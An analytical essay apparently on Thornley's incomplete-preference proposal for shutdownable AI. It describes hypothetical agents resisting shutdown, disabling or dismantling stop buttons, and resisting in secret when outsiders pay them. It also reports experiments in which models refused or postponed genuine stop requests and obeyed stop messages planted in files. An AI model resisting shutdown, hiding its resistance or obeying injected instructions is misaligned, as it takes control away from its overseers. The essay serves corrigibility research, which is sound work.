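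The designer also has to decide what counts as the agent's status quo. Suppose that technicians arrive to reconnect the shutdown button, and the agent could lock them out without sacrificing any other goal. The agent lets them in if its status quo is whatever it is already doing, but locks them out if its status quo is the current condition of the button. A designer might well choose the second definition because it would also lead the agent to stop an intruder from disconnecting a working button. However, if an intruder had already disconnected the button, the agent would keep it disconnected.

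### An agent that won't pay to change the odds

Now suppose that the agent is neutral, and that repairing the button would cost it 1 unit at either length.

| Action | Short life | Long life | Chance of a short life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button disconnected | 5 | 10 | 1% |
| Repair it | 4 | 9 | 90% |

Whether the agent repairs the button or leaves it disconnected, both trajectory lengths remain possible, and leaving it disconnected is better by 1 unit at each length. Neutrality therefore forbids the repair. It would also forbid the agent from giving up 1 unit to disconnect a working button, which is the result developers want, but they can't get that protection from Neutrality without also getting the refusal to repair.

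The neutral agent doesn't refuse to repair the button out of a wish to survive. An agent that maximised expected utility would also refuse, since leaving the button disconnected is worth 9.95 to it on average and repairing it is worth 4.5. But that agent would need more than 5.45 extra units at each length to agree to the repair, while the neutral agent would need only slightly more than 1.

If the repair is free, each action gives 5 in a short life and 10 in a long one. Neutrality can rank one action above another only if it is better at some length, so it doesn't rank these two. Neutrality+ doesn't either, because both score 15. Under Maximality the agent chooses at random, but the theory doesn't specify the odds. The table compares the two kinds of agent.

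| Situation | Inertial agent | Neutral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working button, free to disconnect | Leaves it working | Sometimes disconnects it |
| Working button, costly to disconnect | Leaves it working | Leaves it working |
| Disconnected button, free to reconnect | Leaves it disconnected | Sometimes reconnects it |
| Disconnected button, costly to reconnect | Leaves it disconnected | Leaves it disconnected |

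If a neutral agent can change the connection without using resources, the starting state has less effect over time on whether the button works. Suppose the agent has no memory and a one-in-ten chance of switching the connection at each timestep. After ten timesteps, the button works with a probability of about 55% if it worked at the start and 45% if it didn't. For the inertial agent, the figures would still be 100% and 0%.

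Changes that use no resources are rare, however. Repairs take time, energy or computing power, just as resisting shutdown does. So in most real situations, a neutral agent will leave the button as it is, like an inertial agent.

### When the operators' habits matter

The example so far assumes that the button affects only how long the agent runs. In practice, operators' reasons for pressing a shutdown button affect which lives turn out to be long. This can give a neutral+ agent a reason to repair or disconnect the button. The following case is an inference from Thornley's definitions.

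Suppose the agent's project is equally likely to go well or badly, and the agent must decide whether to repair the button before it knows which. A long life is worth 14 if the project goes well and 6 if it goes badly, which averages 10 as before. A short life is worth 5 either way. With a working button, the operators stop 98% of failing projects and 82% of successful ones, so the chance of a short life is still 90%. But nine out of ten long lives now belong to successful projects, which raises the average value of a long life to 13.2. The repair uses up 1 unit, leaving the agent with 4 in a short life and 12.2 in a long one. With equal scales, repairing the button scores 16.2 and leaving it disconnected scores 15, so the agent repairs it.

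If the operators' habits were reversed, so that they stopped 98% of the projects the agent counts as successful and 82% of the others, a long trajectory with a working button would be worth only 6.8 on average. The agent would not repair a broken button, and if it started with a working one, it would give up as much as 1.6 units at each trajectory length to disconnect it.

This pattern is likely when the agent has bad goals. For example, people will be keenest to stop a paperclip agent when it's making the most paperclips. Such an agent has an incentive to remove any mechanism that would press the button after good news, and to change the habits of people who would do so. This is another form of managing the news, and Soares and colleagues found something similar in the agents they studied. Developers therefore can't assume that a neutral+ agent will leave a working button alone just because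 disconnecting it would use resources.

### The demand for repair

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that does more than stay away from the button. They called an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least tell the programmers about them, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Arbital's *Utility indifference* likewise describes the original aim as an AI that wants its off-switch to keep existing and working.

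In the basic example, a neutral agent fails even the weaker demand. Writing a one-line message to the programmers takes some time, and if the message gains the agent nothing it values, Neutrality also rules out writing it.

Thornley deliberately aims only for agents that allow shutdown, not for the rest of corrigibility, and refers to Rubi Hudson's case for this narrower goal. Training agents to repair safety devices would also be hard because, like an aversion to resisting shutdown, repair has no simple definition. An agent would have to learn which devices are safety measures, when they are broken and how far to go in fixing them. Thorstad also treats repair as a separate problem from getting an agent to stop when asked.

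It is also unclear what resources a corrigible agent should be willing to use to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Soares and colleagues raise this question and warn against answering "at all costs", because an agent built that way might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. By contrast, a neutral agent would use no resources on repairing its shutdown behaviour unless the repair was worth something to it for another reason.

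Thornley's narrower goal is reasonable for an agent that somebody maintains, but it means that his requirements assume a working shutdown system. An agent can fully satisfy Neutrality in a world where nobody can shut it down.

### Armstrong's and Holtman's designs

Thornley nevertheless claims that his design has an advantage over the earlier designs of Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman. He says their agents, which act as if they will certainly keep running, have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands.

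The example shows no such advantage for the neutral agent, whether or not repairing the button lowers utility. In the version of Armstrong's utility indifference that Soares and colleagues tested, the agent considers only the case where nobody presses the button. This agent values leaving the button disconnected at 10 and repairing it at 9, so it doesn't repair it. If repairing it were also worth 10, the agent would be indifferent.

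Thornley's claim is stronger when the fault doesn't affect whether the shutdown signal arrives. He defines shutdown by the signal's arrival, so repairing a cut signal wire only changes the probability of each trajectory length. But if the signal arrives and a faulty brake keeps the agent's machinery running, the trajectory is the same length as it would be without the fault, so the agent can care about what the fault does.

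Suppose the agent values a clean stop at 3 units, repairing the brake subtracts 1 unit at either length, and the signal never comes in the long life. Without the repair, the agent gets 2 in a short life and 10 in a long one. With it, the agent gets 4 and 9. A neutral+ agent with equal scales makes the repair because the total is 13 with it and 12 without. The utility-indifferent agent compares only the long-life values, 10 and 9, so it leaves the brake alone, however bad the result of shutting down without the repair.

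So neutral+ agents can have an incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a command, but they have no general incentive to make sure that the command can reach them. Even the incentive to stay able to respond depends on the agent having good goals. If machinery that kept running after shutdown made extra paperclips worth 3 units, a paperclip agent would give up 1 unit at each length to jam the brake, because it would then score 7 + 9 = 16 instead of 15. The utility-indifferent agent would not give up anything to jam it. Caring about what happens at shutdown can therefore make an agent either safer or more dangerous.

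The claim also needs correcting on both of the older designs. In support of it, Thornley cites the section where Soares and colleagues describe this failure, but they say there that Armstrong's own version avoids it. (Its remaining fault, they add, is that the agent acts as if it had incorrect beliefs and may take bad gambles.)

Holtman's design comes in two versions. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. The agent makes petrol cars until people press a button, and should then switch to electric ones. In one test, a process would destroy its ability to make electric cars at timestep 10 unless it made one car fewer at timestep 3. The basic version did not make this sacrifice, so after the button press it made electric cars for three timesteps and then could make nothing.

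Holtman then added a large penalty for any state in which the agent could achieve less than a set minimum if it had to switch at that moment. The improved agent gave up the car and could still make electric cars. Because the penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, it gives the agent no reason to hurry or delay them. Thornley's criticism therefore applies only to the basic agent.

The penalty probably wouldn't get a disconnected button repaired, though, because it measures how well the agent would do after switching, not whether people can tell it to switch. In Holtman's simulations, the basic agent treats the button much as the neutral agent does. When pressing or disabling the button reduced that timestep's car production by 1%, the agent did neither. When neither action affected production, it was indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and carrying on. If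 doing so raised production by 1%, it would press or disable the button.

Holtman (2020) acknowledges these limits in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*. The later design replaces the button with a terminal through which people can change the agent's goals, and its model assumes that nobody has damaged the terminal. Under further conditions, the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. This removes a motive for seizing the terminal, but the agent also does not prefer control by its developers to control by an intruder.

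Holtman also lists the danger of an agent taking a stop button apart for its parts. The theory implies that a neutral agent will always do this if the parts are worth 1 unit at each trajectory length, because dismantling the button gives 6 and 11 units instead of 5 and 10.

### Getting the button repaired

The simplest remedy is to make repair part of the agent's job. If the agent values a repair at 1.5 units whatever the length of its life, repairing the button gives 5.5 and 10.5 at the two lengths, and Neutrality requires it. The reward has to count at both lengths, because if the agent got it only in a long life, Neutrality wouldn't rank the options and the choice would depend on the scales.

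Soares and colleagues distrust such additions, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. An agent that wants to keep its goals will search for ways around any penalty. The objection is weaker for a neutral agent in the basic example, because that agent has no opposing motive for the penalty to overcome.

But the reward could give the agent a reason to disconnect the button. If a repair earns it 1.5 units and uses up 1, it could disconnect the button without using any and repair it again, gaining half a unit each time. Developers could instead reward the agent for keeping the button in working order, but they would have to define "working" well enough that the agent didn't just fix the indicator light. Too large a reward is also dangerous. Holtman considered a very large penalty for letting anything alter the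 agent's reward function, and concluded that the agent might build elaborate defences against giant meteorites. It would also give in to blackmailers whose threats were barely credible.

Another way to influence a neutral agent is to make the button easier to reconnect than to disconnect. Suppose that reconnecting it takes no extra resources, perhaps because two start-up routines take equally long and one of them restores the link, while disconnecting it always uses some. If the agent has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the restoring routine each time, it would leave the button disconnected after 50 opportunities only about 0.5% of the time. Once it had restored the link, it would have no reason to spend resources breaking it. Making the button hard to reach doesn't have this effect, because repairs then take more effort too. This approach wouldn't work on an inertial agent, which ignores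 a repair that takes no extra resources however often it gets the chance.

The independent shutdown mechanisms that Thornley recommends against accidental blocking also protect against faults, as long as people maintain them. Suppose there are three, each with a 1% chance of failing in any month. If people test and repair them monthly, the chance that all three fail in the same month is one in a million. If nobody repairs them, there is a 9% chance that all three have failed after five years, and a neutral agent could have watched them fail one after another. Extra mechanisms give less protection against an intruder, who can look for all of them or attack whatever they share, such as a power supply or an update server.

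Checking the starting state before release helps with both kinds of agent. Developers should check the whole chain by pressing the real button and seeing the real system stop. This helps most with an inertial agent, which won't undo what they have checked. But a check only covers the arrangement at the time, and an agent can have many starting states, because every restart, software update and new copy begins from whatever arrangement exists at that point.

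Holtman describes a design that depends less on the agent's choices. A remote centre run by people keeps sending the agent signed messages permitting it to continue. If the messages stop, the agent responds as if its stop button had been pressed. Cutting the line therefore shuts the agent down instead of making it unstoppable, so the design doesn't rely on the agent to repair the line. An intruder who wanted to keep the agent running would have to steal the signing key or break the encryption, both of which can be made very difficult. The disadvantage is that an ordinary network fault will also stop the agent, and a neutral agent won't use resources just to prevent this.

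### Writing the status quo down

Could developers keep the stability of inertia without protecting an intruder's work? The December 2025 paper *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also combines incomplete preferences with shutdown, but it uses them to model the human whom the AI assists. A person choosing between two options they can't compare may pick differently on different occasions, and an AI that assumes complete preferences will interpret this as irrationality.

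The paper's solution to the shutdown problem relies on priority and doesn't appeal to a status quo. An instruction to shut down outranks any amount of success at the task, as a word's first letter outranks all later ones in dictionary order. In the example, an AI that received the instruction would stop, however much more it could achieve in a long life. If the wire is cut, the AI never receives the instruction, so the priority has no effect. The AI might still repair the wire if it had learned that its user wanted a working button. That knowledge would lead it to favour the user's arrangement over an intruder's, but it would have to learn this separately from the rule about instructions.

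Developers could also give the agent a written description of the intended starting state, with a working button, and train it to use this description to break ties. The agent would then always reconnect the button when this didn't set back its other goals, and would never disconnect it unless this advanced them. Such a reliable choice is a preference by Thornley's definition, and POST allows it because the lotteries involved have the same possible trajectory lengths. However, a tie-breaker wouldn't get the agent to make a repair that set back its other goals, and an intruder who could rewrite the description could use it against the developers.

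## Outsiders who change the payoffs or send the shutdown signal

The argument that a neutral agent allows shutdown depends on the costly-resistance condition, which usually holds because resisting uses up resources. But anyone who can give the agent something it values can make up for that loss. Thornley listed this problem among the open issues in his 2024 post. He wrote that he had not given it much thought, but that other agents might incur "only very small costs" in getting agents of this kind to do undesirable things.

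### The price of resistance

In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown gives the agent 1 paperclip in a short trajectory and 3 in a long one, while resisting gives 0 and 2. Suppose an outsider offers two extra paperclips for resisting, whatever the trajectory's length. Resisting then gives 2 and 4, which is better at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent always resists. The developers can respond by rewarding the agent for allowing shutdown or penalizing it for resisting.

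| Situation | Allow (short life, long life) | Resist (short life, long life) | Neutral agent | Expected paperclips (allow, resist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | Allows | 1.2, 1.8 |
| Outsider pays 2 for resisting | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | Resists | 1.2, 3.8 |
| Developers respond by paying 2 for allowing | 3, 5 | 2, 4 | Allows | 3.2, 3.8 |
| Developers respond by deducting 2 for resisting | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | Allows | 1.2, 1.8 |

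An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists in every row, including the first, where nobody pays it anything.

These cases are inferences from Thornley's definitions. In general, when no payment varies with trajectory length, a neutral agent resists shutdown if the outsider's payment is larger than what the agent loses by resisting plus whatever the developers have added. It allows shutdown if the payment is smaller, and chooses at random if the two are equal. Here the agent loses 1 paperclip by resisting, so any payment above 1 makes it resist.

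The offer needed to influence the agent doesn't depend on what it could do with a longer life. Suppose it would make 200 paperclips at the second timestep instead of 2. An outsider would still need to offer only slightly more than 1 paperclip, and without an outsider, the developers wouldn't need to offer anything. An expected utility maximiser would expect 21 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 180 from resisting, so its developers would have to offer more than 159 to stop it resisting. Neutrality therefore lets anyone influence the agent's choice with a small offer. This is a large advantage when only the developers can make offers, but a smaller one when other people can too.

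A payment changes a neutral agent's choice only if it depends on what the agent does. Suppose the outsider promises 100 paperclips for a long life, whether or not the agent resisted. Allowing shutdown then gives 1 paperclip in a short life and 103 in a long one, while resisting gives 0 and 102, so the neutral agent still allows it. The same promise would give an expected utility maximiser a much stronger reason to survive. Likewise, developers won't affect the neutral agent's choice if they compensate it for every early shutdown, whatever it did beforehand. They have to reward cooperation or penalise resistance, so they need to be able to tell the two apart.

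An outsider might also offer paperclips that the agent gets only if it resists and has a long life. If the offer is above 1 paperclip, Neutrality no longer ranks the options. A neutral+ agent with equal scales would resist for any offer above 2. If its developers had made short lives count three times as much as long ones, it would resist only for offers above 4.

As in Work or Steal, an outsider could also pay the agent to do something that made early shutdown nearly certain, by offering slightly more at each trajectory length than the agent would otherwise lose.

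The control tests by Cullen and colleagues suggest that trained models do respond to payoffs in this way. Models trained with DReST nearly always took an action that raised their score at one shutdown time without lowering it at the other.

### Defences against someone who pays

Thornley proposed several defences for agents that take their own survival as evidence of power, but these are less reassuring when someone rewards the agent for resisting shutdown.

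One possible safeguard is to train the agent to have an aversion to resisting shutdown. This only increases what an outsider must offer the agent to resist, by an amount equal to the strength of the aversion. If the agent dislikes resisting as much as losing a tenth of a paperclip, the outsider has to offer more than 1.1 paperclips instead of more than 1. An aversion that covers only some methods of resisting gives even less protection, because an outsider can make offers for using the other methods. A strong and general aversion would work much better, but if developers could reliably train one, they would have less need for POST.

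Thornley also suggests that people could pledge to stop supporting or trading with any agent they notice resisting. Suppose that losing this support would leave the agent 5 paperclips worse off in a long life but no worse off in a short one, where there would be no time left to trade. For a neutral+ agent with equal scales, the amount an outsider must offer at each length to induce resistance then rises from 1 paperclip to 3.5. This looks like a good defence, but it assumes that people always notice the resistance.

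If people notice only some attempts to resist shutdown, the agents that survive will mostly be those that nobody noticed. Suppose people notice half of all attempts, and stop nine in ten of the agents they notice resisting but only one in ten of those they don't. Only a tenth of the long lives then involve a loss of support, so the pledge counts as a loss of 0.5 paperclips instead of 5, and the outsider's price falls to 1.25. A fine that people could still collect after shutting the agent down would work better, because it would apply in nine out of ten short lives. A fine of 5 paperclips would bring the price back up to 3.5, as long as the agent cared about losing them.

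Thornley also argues that a neutral agent resists in whatever way uses the fewest resources, which will usually be in plain view. But the outsider can reward the agent for resisting secretly. Suppose resisting openly uses up 1 paperclip and resisting secretly uses up 1.5. If the outsider offers 2 paperclips only for secret resistance, the agent gets 1.5 in a short life and 3.5 in a long one by resisting secretly. That is better than allowing shutdown or resisting openly, so the agent resists in secret. The outsider has to offer only half a paperclip more for secret resistance than for open resistance, and has good reason to do so if it wants the resistance to succeed.

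So one of Thornley's three points, the one about visible resistance, fails against this kind of outsider. The pledge helps to the extent that people can detect resistance and still penalise an agent they have stopped. The stronger the aversion is, the more it helps, but developers have to choose its strength before they know what anyone will offer.

Developers could instead train the agent to place no value on anything it receives in return for resisting shutdown, so that the size of the offer wouldn't matter. POST allows this because it lets developers choose the agent's preferences among lives of equal length. But the agent would have to recognise such offers. A company might offer it cheap computing power on servers that the agent's operators can't switch off, without mentioning shutdown. An agent with a lot of work to do would have an ordinary reason to accept.

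Another option is to give shutdown absolute priority. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) cites a proof from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that no finite penalty can express a rule against ever disobeying a shutdown command, because a large enough reward would outweigh it. If a neutral agent instead ranked every way of allowing shutdown above every way of resisting it, at each trajectory length, no reward could get it to resist.

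This would be compatible with Neutrality but not with Neutrality+ in its present form. Thornley's proof of Neutrality+ assumes that the agent has an ordinary utility function at each length, and one of the axioms behind that assumption rules out absolute priorities. In practice, an agent unsure whether an action counts as resisting would also give up any amount of useful work to make it slightly less likely that it was resisting. If it also put obeying a stop command above everything else, it would stop for anyone it mistook for its operator, however important its work.

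### What counts as a signal

If shutdown means receiving a specific signal, as Thornley suggests, an outsider who can imitate that signal doesn't need to offer the agent any incentive. How a neutral agent would respond to a forged signal depends on the exact definition of shutdown, and the following points are inferences from that definition.

If any signal in the right format counts as shutdown, a forged signal ends the agent's trajectory just as a genuine one does. The agent then has no reason to use resources to check who sent a signal, because checking would only affect how long it runs.

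If only a genuine signal ends the trajectory, stopping for a forged one is like being hit by a car in the litter-collecting example. The agent loses the chance to do useful work, but the length of its trajectory doesn't change, so it has a reason to check whether a signal is genuine. But an agent that isn't sure might reason that, if the signal is genuine, its trajectory is already over and nothing it does now matters. It would then have a reason to treat every doubtful signal as forged and keep working.

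Developers can avoid both problems by having a separate controller check each signal and, if it is genuine, stop the agent's process directly. The agent then wouldn't have to judge whether a signal was genuine, but its preferences would still matter, because an agent with the wrong preferences might interfere with the controller.

### Genuine and planted stop requests

The experiments that Biyani and colleagues published in October 2026 show what can go wrong when current models have to decide for themselves whether a request to stop is genuine. The seven models tested were ordinary commercial and open-weights systems that had not been trained to satisfy POST, so the results can't show whether POST-agents would allow shutdown.

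The researchers inserted six versions of a stop request at ten points in each of 150 recorded tasks or sessions, 50 from each of three collections. One version simply told the model to stop. Others mentioned a production failure, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget. The model could stop, ask to postpone, refuse, or have a controller check the request's digital signature. The model's instructions had already identified the trusted operator's key. Each signature covered the wording of the request, the task and the time of issue, so it couldn't authenticate a different request.

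Before adding the signature check, the researchers tried the same six requests as plain text, with no trusted operator, and also ran a test in which stopping was the wrong response. For that test, they planted a message in files and database results that the model read while working. The message said that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt. Each model saw 32 of these messages and had no way to check them.

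The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without check | Planted requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
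| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

The first two columns aren't fully comparable. Without the check, the researchers counted every reply that didn't register a decision as non-compliance, but with it, they put replies that neither registered a decision nor continued the task in a separate category. It is fairer to compare how often each model registered a stop. Adding the check raised this rate from 52.5% to 73.9% for Qwen, from 70.9% to 94.1% for Kimi and from 77.0% to 93.9% for Fable. The other models improved less, except DeepSeek, which fell from 93.3% to 71.5%. The check therefore helped most models on these tasks, but by less than the table suggests.

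When the models couldn't check whether a request was genuine, those that stopped most readily for genuine requests were mostly also the easiest to stop with planted ones. Gemini stopped for nearly every request of either kind. Qwen never obeyed a planted request, but it also ignored or refused almost half of the genuine ones. DeepSeek did fairly well on both, so a model can partly use context to tell them apart.

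The test of planted messages was small and used only one wording, the one that models obeyed most often when the message was genuine. Without the check, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 3.1% for this wording and 31.1% for the budget warning. Planted messages with other wordings might have stopped fewer models.

### Why an optional check isn't enough

Biyani and colleagues didn't test planted requests with the signature check available. In the main experiment, every request was genuine, and on the two benchmarks every check that the controller accepted came back positive. So it is unclear what these models would do if a signature check failed.

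Making a check available may not be enough. A signature protects an agent only if something requires one before the agent stops. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped in 99.7% of cases but obtained a confirmed signature in only 6.9%. It nearly always stopped without checking, so it would probably have stopped for many forged requests too. Grok obtained confirmation in 83.6% of cases, although it could also have stopped without it.

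This is another argument for a separate controller. If only the controller can stop the agent, and it rejects unsigned requests, then a sentence in a spreadsheet has no authority. But the agent also has to learn this. If it reads the sentence and decides to stop working, an outsider has stopped it, even if its process is still running.

Authentication also removes an excuse for not stopping. Among non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, 38.6% described the request as suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, and few used the authentication check. Qwen failed to comply in 1.8% of cases where it had obtained confirmation and 28.7% of cases where it had not. This difference doesn't prove that checking made Qwen more compliant, because Qwen chose when to check and may have checked the requests it was already likely to obey.

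In the recorded conversations with developers, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the controller had confirmed the signature. Some models prioritized the task or finishing work that was nearly done. A few accepted the request but used the command for postponing it. A signature can't help when an agent knows who is asking and still prefers more time. Thornley's proposal is meant to remove that preference, so it addresses a different cause of non-compliance.

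The experiment also tested only what models do after a shutdown request arrives. As Biyani and colleagues point out, a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would have counted as fully compliant. Neutrality is supposed to prevent this interference. To test whether it does, an experiment would have to give agents some influence over whether anyone sends the request.

### Who should hold the key

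A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key, but not whether the right person used it or who should have had it. Perez argues that a kill switch is therefore an institution as well as a device. Someone has to decide who may stop a system, what evidence they need and whose knowledge counts.

His first example is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press. Letting anyone press it is sensible because the danger is easy to see and stopping is usually safe. But people may not press it when they should. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. The man died ten days later. People can also press the button for no reason and injure riders with the sudden stop.

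If developers give many people keys for sending a valid shutdown signal, someone is more likely to stop a dangerous AI agent in time, but someone is also more likely to lose or misuse a key. Wrongly stopping an agent that sorts old files does little harm, so its developers can give keys out freely. If an agent manages a hospital's supplies, its developers need tighter control over the keys and a way to keep the hospital running after a stop. Neutrality doesn't help the agent tell these cases apart, since a neutral agent won't give anything up just to avoid a wrongful shutdown.

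A government may also have a claim to a shutdown key. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but withdrew the models from everyone, because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. If an agent recognised only its developer's key, a government would have to rely on the developer to pass on an order to stop. If the agent also recognised a government's key, officials could stop it over the developer's objections, but so could anyone who stole that key.

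There is little law yet on how to make this choice. Perez examined forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when the system may restart.
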